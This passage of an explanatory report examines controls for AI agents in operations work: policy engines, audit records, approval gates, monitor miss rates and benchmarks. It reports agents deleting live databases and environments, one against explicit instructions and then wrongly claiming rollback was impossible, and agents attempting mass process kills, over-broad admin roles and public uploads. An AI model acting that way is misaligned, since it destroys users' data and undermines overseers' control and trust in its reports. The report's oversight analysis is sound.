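  "agent": "ops-07",
  "task_set_by": "j.ortega",
  "purpose": "reports slow, ticket 5512",
  "action": "restart",
  "resource": "invoice-service",
  "facts": { "group": "billing" },
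  "decision": "allow",
  "rule": "P1", "rule_version": 41,
  "rule_approved_by": "s.okafor",
  "rule_owner": "m.lind" }
```

An investigator who has the rule version and the facts can run the request again and get the same answer. Without them, the investigator could only test today's rules on today's data, which may give a different answer. A person's approval is often worse evidence in this respect, because a click doesn't record the approver's reasons. But the record proves only that P1 allowed the restart, not that anyone considered the invoices.

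The agent needs its own identity in the record. The EU standard requires firms to identify each person and system uniquely, and to be able to tell at all times which user took an action. If twenty agents share one account, nobody can tell which of them restarted the service or who gave it the task. The standard also requires firms to document a change's purpose and expected outcome. An agent can write this itself, but a reference to the original request is better evidence than the agent's account of why it acted.

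The record lists three people, and each has an excuse. Ortega asked for faster reports, not a restart of the invoice service. Okafor approved P1 before that service was added to the group. Lind owns the rule but didn't edit the group. A company should therefore decide in advance who answers for what a rule allows. RSM Canada's *COSO aligns AI governance with internal control guidance* summarises advice from COSO, whose internal control framework many companies use, that accountability stays with the owners of each control, who must produce evidence that it works in practice. On that view, Lind should answer for the restart, and so should have been told when the group changed.

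Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* reports that COSO wants approval and segregation of duties to depend on the risk of each use of AI. Accounting Today's *COSO releases guidance on internal controls for AI* adds that people should review a sample of transactions. If a fleet took 1,000 actions a day, reviewing 50 of them at two minutes each would take an hour and forty minutes. If 1% of actions were faulty, the sample would have about a 39% chance of including at least one faulty action in a day, and a 92% chance over five days. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find a rule that fails repeatedly. But it has only a 5% chance of including a particular deletion, and the review happens after the data is gone.

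### Whether a second agent can be the independent reviewer

A company might hope to satisfy segregation of duties by having one agent propose a change and another approve it. CM-3 and PCI DSS don't explicitly rule this out. NIST plans guidance on applying its controls to single agents and teams of agents, but in October its project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both as proposals. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.)

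Two agents aren't independent in the sense auditors care about if one person controls both. An employee who can write the reviewing agent's instructions can tell it to approve everything, and so can an outsider who steals that employee's password. Different people with separate credentials would have to control the two agents.

Independence from fraud doesn't guarantee independence from error. Suppose that each of two reviewers misses a share *m* of dangerous actions, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss the same action is

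*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

Anthropic's model-based reviewer missed 11% of dangerous commands in the August experiment. If two such reviewers had uncorrelated errors, 1.2% of dangerous commands would get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 6.1% would, and if the reviewers always made the same mistakes, 11% would. Copies of one model, trained on the same data and given the same instructions, probably have strongly correlated errors. People's errors are somewhat correlated with a model's too. In the same experiment, testers refused 15% of the commands that the model blocked but only 5% of those it allowed.

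Having agents check each other creates problems besides shared errors. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine (one manager and eight coders), all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to meet both targets. The researchers measured the share of sepsis cases that each program caught.

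Teams using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model scored 59 points lower than a single agent using it. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for two other models. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix the problem when they noticed patients at risk. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which people fail to act because they assume somebody else will.

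The table shows how much various arrangements improved on the ordinary team, averaged over the models. The last column is the share of each improvement that the researchers could explain by more testing, discovery and repair of harm.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
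| Team with a written safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with one agent in charge of safety | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with both the document and the safety lead | 32 points | 62% |

Srinivasan and colleagues also tested approval gates in which another agent had to approve each coder's part before the coder could finish. They tried dedicated reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and a manager who reviewed everything, then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap.

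This is fairly strong evidence against assuming that an agent's approval makes a team safe, but it doesn't show that agents are bad reviewers in general. Anthropic's reviewer did well when it only had to decide whether a single command was dangerous, whereas the sepsis teams had to notice a problem with the whole system and choose between safety and cost. In a second task, a news recommender, the gaps were only 3 to 17 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained them less well. The study also relied on a model to label the agents' behaviour. Every team ran on one model, so the study can't show whether a reviewer based on a different model would do better.

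Putting one agent in charge as safety lead made the agents test more. A written document helped somewhat, apparently by making them more cautious, but it didn't increase testing. A company with excellent rules but nobody responsible for the overall result may also test too little. But the safety lead could edit any file to fix a problem, so it both made changes and judged them, which segregation of duties forbids. An operations team could let the lead investigate anything and propose repairs, but send those repairs through the same policy engine as everyone else's changes.

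A person or a company still has to answer for what the lead does, because an agent can't lose its job or pay compensation.

### The case for a name on each approval

Defenders of human approval can reply that accountability works best before any harm is done. An approver knows that colleagues will ask about a deletion if it goes wrong, so they have a reason to check it while it can still be stopped. A rule's owner feels that pressure months earlier, about a whole class of actions, and any blame comes after the data is gone. Anthropic's experiment couldn't test this because its testers would not have had to answer for any damage.

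The argument is weaker for frequent approvals. As before, let *p* be the chance that something is wrong and *c* the chance that an approver who looks would catch it. An approver who thinks only about their own time and reputation will look if

*c* × *p* × *B* > *r*,

where *r* is the time it takes to look and *B* is the blame they would avoid, measured in the working time they would give up to avoid it. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a two-minute look catches half of those, *B* has to be worth more than 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours of work. For a rule that has a one in ten chance of being wrong, and takes an hour to review with the same chance of success, 20 hours is enough. Even if the reviewer expects to escape blame half the time, the threshold rises only to 40 hours. On these made-up but plausible figures, personal responsibility gives people a better reason to read a rule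 than to read a routine request. For a rare action that is often wrong, the comparison could easily go the other way.

Naming an approver can also assign blame without providing a check. Somebody who has to approve 1,000 actions in a shift can't look properly at each one, and it would be unfair to hold them responsible for missing the one that mattered. Regulators could make this worse or better, depending on how they test for oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests that range from checklists to experiments on whether oversight works. A company with an Approve button and a named approver would probably pass a checklist, but it might fail an experiment that planted dangerous requests and counted how many the approver refused.

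The owner of a rule can also become accountable in name only. A rule may stay in force long after its author has changed jobs. To keep somebody accountable, a company could make each rule expire unless a current employee renews it, and give that employee the authority to suspend the rule and time to review the actions it has allowed.

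## Which actions still need a person

Some actions could do so much harm that a person should decide on them first, even though a rule's owner can answer for an incident afterwards. Documented incidents help to identify those actions, because we can ask whether an approval, a rule or a staged rollout would have stopped each incident.

### Amazon's Cost Explorer interruption

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, failed in one of the company's 39 geographic regions. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, as summarised by GeekWire, that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This is proposal (c) from the billing example, carried out on a real service. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

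Amazon blames the interruption on user error rather than AI. It says the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions), and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. It also says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation before every action by default, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

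These accounts differ more about blame than about events. The role allowed the deletion and, if the newspaper's sources are right, the agent chose to carry it out. They also dispute a second incident. Amazon called the claim that the incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Amazon then made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the requirement covers access for agents. A colleague who reviews access decides once what an engineer or agent may do, and later actions can run without further approval. In this case, access was probably the right thing for a person to review. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion, whereas a permission prompt would have gone to the engineer who wanted the problem fixed.

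### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), which draws on Financial Times and CNBC reports. NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, gives figures for two of them. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost 120,000 orders. According to the documents, Q, one of Amazon's AI assistants, was partly to blame. On 5 March, the site lost 6.3 million orders after somebody deployed a production change without the formal documentation and approval process.

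Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, probably the one on 2 March, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also concedes that its systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

The company's response is disputed too. Fortune (2026) reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the site's technology, wanted more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. The Financial Times also reported that an early draft of a meeting document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting.

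NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review each change, record it in an approval tool, and use an automated system that enforced Amazon's reliability rules. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". If the reset applied to every change on those systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it, Amazon's denial could be literally true even though AI-assisted changes now faced more review.

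Treadwell called the friction temporary and promised "more durable solutions", including deterministic safeguards (fixed rules) and agentic ones. So Amazon added people while it built automated checks, which is roughly what supporters of policy-as-code would recommend during a transition.

A 90-day reset that began in March would have ended in June, and it's unclear whether Amazon kept the second reviewer after that. Amazon has since kept encouraging fast, AI-heavy work. In an October memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) told engineers that AI will be central to their work and that long-term outcomes are the best measure of it. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) describes an AWS team that took less than a week to turn an idea for an open-source AI model into a public release.

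AWS now also sells a replacement for step-by-step review. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports that on 1 December AWS released a preview of a service called Greenlight, which turns a customer's guidelines into fixed rules and uses mathematical proof to check that agents can't break them. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, adds that Greenlight looks for combinations of access that could allow an unintended action. Amazon blames a similar fault for the Cost Explorer interruption. But Greenlight is a product for AWS's customers and may be unrelated to the safeguards Treadwell planned for the shopping site.

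### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit. He had told the agent to make no changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried one and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that Replit would automatically keep development and production databases apart. That change would protect customers even when an agent ignored its instructions.

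In early 2026, an AI agent deleted a live course platform while its owner watched. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the platform, DataTalks.Club, was using Anthropic's Claude Code to set up another website with Terraform, which records the resources it manages in a state file. His state file was on an old computer, and without it Terraform began creating duplicate resources, so he asked the agent to remove them. The agent later loaded the old state file, which listed the course platform, and announced that it would run Terraform's "destroy" command. Grigorev has written that he didn't stop it because this sounded logical.

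The command erased the platform's database, which held about two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic snapshots. AWS support found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it about a day later. He then turned on deletion protection, which makes the cloud provider refuse to delete a database until someone turns the setting off. He also decided to review every Terraform plan and run destructive commands himself.

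### Near misses at Anthropic

Anthropic has published three cases in which its model-based reviewer stopped agents used by its staff. In one, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs software. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. In another, somebody asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control. In the third, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.

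Anthropic chose these examples to show its reviewer working, so they don't measure how often it fails. But they show that a capable agent may propose drastic actions during ordinary work, even when no attacker is involved. The billing request is especially worrying because a role remains in place after the task ends. If the agent had obtained full control, every later mistake could have done much wider damage.

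### What would have stopped each one

The table gives a judgement for each case, on the assumption that somebody had written the rule beforehand and that the agent couldn't bypass the enforcement point.

| Case | A person's approval | A written rule | Staging or reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer, December 2025 | probably, if a second engineer had seen the plan | yes, a role that can't delete | partly, by building the new environment first |
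| Amazon retail, 2 March 2026 | only if the reviewer knew the advice was outdated | unlikely | probably, by limiting the spread |
| Amazon retail, 5 March 2026 | possibly, but the change bypassed the process | could have enforced the process | unclear |
| Replit, July 2025 | probably, since the owner had forbidden changes | yes, no deletion of live databases | a rollback restored the data |
| DataTalks.Club, 2026 | no, the owner let the command run | yes, deletion protection | no, but a hidden copy survived |
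| Mass process kill | doubtful late in a long session | yes, a limit on pods per command | yes, by starting with one pod |
| Full administrative role | only if the reviewer knew what the role allowed | yes, no agent may grant it | no, the access is complete at once |
| Report on a public site | probably, if the prompt showed the destination | yes, uploads only to approved sites | no, one copy is enough |

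Simple rules would have stopped six of the eight. The rules look more obvious in hindsight than they were, but a team can think of protecting its production database without first having an outage.

The outdated wiki is the clearest case for requiring a person. Policy presumably allowed the engineer's action, and no policy engine would have detected that the information behind it was outdated. A colleague who knew the system might have. But the engineer had already believed the advice, so a second approval would have been useful only from someone with different knowledge.

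These cases come from public reports, which leave out most of the accidents that an approver stopped, so the table probably understates how much approval prevents. It also leaves out harm that nobody traced to an agent, such as a year of overpaying for a server.

### When a human gate is worth its cost

The formula for approval gates at the start weighed the harm a gate prevents against the time spent waiting. A fuller version also counts the reviewer's time. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *c* the chance that the reviewer would catch it, *L* the loss it would cause, *R* the cost of the review, and *D* the cost of the delay. The gate is worth having if

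*p* × *c* × *L* > *R* + *D*.

Dividing both sides by *p* × *L* gives the catch rate at which the gate breaks even:

*c* = (*R* + *D*) / (*p* × *L*).

The following numbers are invented. A reviewer's time costs $2 a minute. The company loses $5 for each minute billing reports are down and 50 cents for each minute they are slow.

- Restart (a) needs a two-minute review after a 20-minute wait, which costs $104. A mistaken restart loses $50.
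- Larger servers (b) need five minutes from somebody in finance, who replies after four hours, for a total of $130. If finance wouldn't have wanted them, the company wastes $350 a month for three months before anybody notices.
- Rebuild (c) needs a half-hour review and an hour's delay, which cost $360. Losing the database costs $200,000.

| Action | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Cost of the gate | Catch rate needed |
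|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) restart | 2% | $50 | $104 | impossible (over 100%) |
| (b) larger servers | 30% | $1,050 | $130 | 41% |
| (c) delete and rebuild | 5% | $200,000 | $360 | 3.6% |
| (c) with a safe copy of the data | 5% | $2,000 | $360 | impossible (over 100%) |
| deleting the old environment a month later | 2% | $200,000 | $60 | 1.5% |

The restart again fails the test even with a perfect reviewer. The rebuild justifies a gate even if reviewers catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did. But that conclusion depends on the guess about how often the agent is wrong. If only 1% of rebuilds were wrong, reviewers would need to catch 18% of the wrong ones to justify the gate, which is more than the testers caught.

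The last two rows show that with a safe copy, the rebuild no longer needs approval, and a person decides only whether to delete the old environment. Reviewing that deletion takes the reviewer half an hour and delays nobody else.

The agent can upgrade to the larger servers before a person decides whether to keep them. Suppose somebody in finance would reject unwanted servers nine times out of ten. Asking beforehand saves about $280 on average and costs $130, for a net gain of about $150. If the agent upgrades immediately and finance answers within a week, an unwanted upgrade wastes only about $80. Asking still takes $10 of somebody's time but no longer delays customers' reports, and the net gain rises to about $250.

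The formula can also show where a reviewer's effort is most useful. Suppose that restarting a service nobody has examined has a 5% chance of destroying $20,000 worth of work, as restarting the invoice service might. A reviewer would need to catch only about one in ten of the destructive restarts to justify the $104 gate, but a reviewer who doesn't open the start-up script will catch almost none. The service's owner could read the script once, at a cost of perhaps $60, and make every later restart safer.

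A gate also adds cost when reviewers refuse actions that were fine. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused about 8% of harmless requests when given the shortest description. If refusing a necessary rebuild costs $1,000 in further outage, these refusals add about $80 on average to the cost of that gate, too little to change the answer. For frequent, urgent repairs, they could matter more than the reviewer's time.

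### A gate behind a policy check

Putting a policy engine before a human reviewer lets each catch what the other misses, but it also makes harmful requests rarer among those the reviewer sees. Suppose agents propose 1,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and the rules block 8 of those 10. A person who reviews everything that passes now sees 2 harmful requests among 992, or about one in 500 instead of one in 100.

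The two that remain are also likely to be harder to recognise, since rules catch the obvious ones. Anthropic's testers did worst on the commands that the model had missed. A reviewer who knows that a request has already passed a check may also reasonably trust the check.

If these effects cut the reviewer's catch rate from 50% to 20%, the gate stops 0.4 harmful actions a day. At two minutes each, the reviews take 33 hours a day, or about 83 hours for each harmful action stopped. The company is still safer than with the rules alone, because 1.6 harmful actions a day get through instead of 2, but few companies would spend that much time to prevent most kinds of harm.

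The policy engine can help the reviewer more by sending only selected requests. Suppose it lets most requests run and sends the reviewer 20 that involve large deletions, new permissions or unfamiliar services. If those include one of the two remaining harmful actions, one request in 20 is bad and the reviewer has ten minutes for each. With a 50% catch rate, the gate stops slightly more harm than before and takes a tenth of the time. These gains depend on how well the engine selects requests, which a team can check by reviewing a random sample of those it didn't send.

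### Sorting the actions

The suitable control for an action depends largely on whether a rule can decide whether to allow it, whether someone can undo it, and how many users it could affect.

| | Few users affected | Many users affected |
|---|---|---|
| A rule can decide; reversible | run it (restart one report server) | run it in stages (change a setting on 200 servers) |
| A rule can decide; irreversible | run it after a delay (delete an expired test database) | refuse it (delete the billing database) |
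| No rule can decide; reversible | run it and tell the owner (enlarge the report servers) | a person approves the plan, then stages (move billing to another region) |
| No rule can decide; irreversible | one person approves (erase one customer's disputed records) | two people approve (email corrected bills to every customer) |

"Refuse it" means that the agent can't offer an Approve button. Someone who wants to delete the billing database can do so from their own account or have the rule's owner write a narrow exception. Both take more effort than a click, which is useful because such requests should be rare.

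Rules are usually not enough to decide on an action when the decision depends on what people want or what other teams are doing. For example, only a person can decide whether to move billing to another region during the week of an audit. Once someone has decided, the agent can carry out the dozens of steps without asking about each one, provided the rules restrict it to the plan.

Actions that change the controls themselves should go in the bottom right-hand cell of the table, whatever their immediate effect. Granting a role, editing a rule, switching off a log or shortening the life of a snapshot may affect no users today, and each takes seconds to undo. The harm comes later, when another mistake happens and the defences against it are weaker. In the Cost Explorer case, nobody would have noticed the broad role until something used it.

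The table also covers only catching errors and deciding what people want. Some organisations will need a named approver for other changes to meet legal and audit requirements.

### How AWS divides the work

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* sorts agents' actions into three tiers. Read-only actions run without approval. Low-risk changes need one reviewer. Financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which may mean several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel.

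This is stricter than the table above about restarts and looser about secrets. A reviewer would have to approve the restart at 3:47 a.m., even though the delay does more harm than a mistaken restart would. An agent could read a password without asking, although reading a secret is better treated as an irreversible action.

AWS reduces the first difference by allowing "persistent trust grants", in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and later matching actions run without approval. It recommends limiting each grant to a specific command, type of argument or resource, and advises against grants that cover every action of a given type. Policy P1, which lets the agent restart anything in the billing group, arguably follows this advice because it names one command and one group. But it still allowed the restart that cleared the invoice queue, so a grant limited to named services would be safer.

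The tiers depend on software that rates the risk of each request. AWS says this rating must come from fixed rules, because a model that reads the same text as the agent could be misled by the same hidden instructions and mark a dangerous request as low-risk. A model's rating can be an extra input, but the rules determine the final rating.

AWS also wants reviewers to see the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences. Anthropic's model-based reviewer never sees the agent's reasoning, and human reviewers may also need some protection from being persuaded by it. Grigorev, for example, let the "destroy" command run because the agent's reason sounded logical. Reviewers might do better to see the facts and consequences first and the agent's argument last.

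If nobody answers in time, AWS's usual fallback is to block the action. That is sensible for a deletion, but blocking a restart leaves the service broken. A team could set the fallback separately for each type of action, using the same comparison of loss and delay.

AWS's *Balancing speed and safety*, a framework for coding agents published in August 2026, sets out when to use rules, models and people. Rules handle any condition that someone can state exactly, such as a ban on passwords in code. Models check for changes that satisfy every rule but don't meet the specification. People make the risk decisions that rules and models can't. AWS warns that sending everything to a person encourages reflexive approval, and it calls human review "a secondary control, not a guarantee".

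Even so, it recommends human approval for most pull requests. It suggests one approval after the security scans and another before production, with a second reviewer for sensitive or unfamiliar changes. Low-risk changes "might be eligible" for automatic approval as tools improve. The approver before production sees only changes that the scans, a model and a first reviewer have passed, so that approval is the most exposed to the loss of vigilance described above. The second approval makes more sense if it covers a different question, such as whether this is a good time to release.

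Anthropic's Claude Code team also combines automated checks, AI reviews, and risk-based human approval for its own product, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026). Although the company has replaced most permission prompts, people still approve some of its code.

### How well agents run systems now

The chance that an agent is wrong, *p*, was a guess in all of these calculations. Benchmarks give some idea of it, but the answer depends heavily on the conditions. On SREGym, which gives an agent one fault at a time in a live test system, the best agents diagnose up to 72.6% of faults and fix up to 78.5%. (The "SRE" stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.)

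*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and argues that real operations are harder. In its benchmark, about 60 faults occur in a live application within an hour, with around six active at any moment. Nobody tells the agent that something has broken, so it has to work out what is wrong from a stream of alerts. It gets just under two minutes at a time to investigate and act, and the benchmark removes each fault after four to twelve minutes.

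An agent earns a third of the credit for a fault by linking it to the right alerts, another third by also naming the faulty service and the cause, and the last third by also repairing it in time. An agent that fully diagnosed every fault but repaired none would score 67 out of 100.

The best of ten methods scored 41.3, almost all of it from diagnosis. It combined fixed rules for grouping alerts with one language model call per interval. A rule-based program with no language model came second, with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. Only the top-scoring method took any fault through all three stages, one of 57 in one run and two of 59 in another.

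Acting was sometimes worse than doing nothing. Tian and colleagues measured the errors and delays that users experienced and compared them with those in a run where nobody intervened. In 7 of the 19 combinations of method and model, including the rule-based program, users were worse off on average. The worst combination increased the disruption by half.

No agent attempted any of the benchmark's forbidden operations, such as deleting the whole test environment. But one agent aimed 35% of its interventions at services outside the incident it was trying to fix. A policy engine that checked only the forbidden list would have allowed all of those interventions. A rule limiting repairs to services with an active alert might have stopped some, but it could also have blocked a repair to a service that was causing problems without triggering an alert.

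The results probably understate what agents can do. Tian and colleagues tested only two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with less than $8 to spend on each run, and introduced faults far more often than they occur in a typical hour of production. One agent handled 16.7% of faults from start to finish in runs with five faults, compared with none in the full test. Those runs were also shorter and differed in other ways, so the lighter load may not explain the whole gap.

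Requiring human approval wouldn't have helped these agents. The faults last at most twelve minutes, so a 20-minute wait for approval would have reduced the repair rate to zero. In one run, Claude Code correctly identified a faulty service, but then tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the policy layer rejected. It reached the right rollback two minutes before the fault ended, too late for it to take effect. It needed a better first action, and perhaps a rule to try rollback first when a fault follows a recent change.

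The contrast between the benchmarks suggests giving agents more freedom during single, well-understood faults than during a large outage. The policy engine could enforce this, for example by letting an agent restart services while no more than two incidents are open and requiring a person to coordinate repairs when more are open.

### What record should earn wider permission

Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, argues that small error rates are too high for long jobs. As Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, reports, he calculated that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 loops correctly. The exact figure is

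0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

This assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them makes the job fail. If rules stopped nine errors in ten, the chance of success would rise to about 90%. It would also rise if the agent could notice and undo its mistakes. An agent's record therefore has to describe the whole system, including the model, the rules and the ways to undo mistakes.

The break-even formula can show how good that record must be. An agent can do without a gate once its chance of a harmful action falls below

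*p* = (*R* + *D*) / (*c* × *L*).

If an agent has made no mistakes in *n* independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. If the highest acceptable error rate is *p*, the agent therefore needs a clean record of about 3/*p* attempts.

For the larger servers, with the invented costs and a 90% catch rate, the threshold is about 14%, so 21 upgrades in a row that finance was happy with would be enough. For the rebuild, with a 50% catch rate and no safe copy, the threshold is 0.36%. Meeting it would take about 830 flawless rebuilds, or more than two centuries for a team that rebuilds an environment four times a year. One mistake would raise the requirement to about 1,300 rebuilds.

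A good record can therefore justify letting agents act without approval when the actions are frequent and the possible harm is moderate, but not when the actions are rare and could be disastrous. For those, the team has to reduce the possible loss, by making copies or delaying deletion, or keep requiring a person's approval. Runs in a test environment can add to an agent's record only as far as the test resembles the real system. For example, an agent could rebuild a copy of the billing environment 830 times without once doing so while a colleague was restoring a backup.

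A team also has to be careful about what it counts:

- Approvals are weak evidence of success. Microsoft suggests letting its agent act alone on the patterns that people consistently approve, but people who approve 97% of requests will consistently approve almost everything. The team should check what happened after each action, and for deletions it should wait long enough for somebody to miss the data.
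- Each type of action needs its own record. Ten thousand harmless reads are no evidence that an agent can resize a database.
- Attempts that share a cause aren't independent. If 500 copies of an agent follow the same instruction on the same quiet afternoon, their success is closer to one observation than to 500.
- A new model, a new tool or a rewritten instruction can change the agent's behaviour, so old results count for less. Replaying past incidents against the new version would be a cheap way to find out how much less.

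A team can widen an agent's permissions in stages, much as it would roll out a software release. An agent that has restarted report servers safely might next get permission to restart them in a second region, and later to restart other services whose owners have checked the start-up scripts. The team should decide beforehand which failures would justify withdrawing a permission, and have the policy engine withdraw it automatically, because people used to an agent's help will be slow to give it up.
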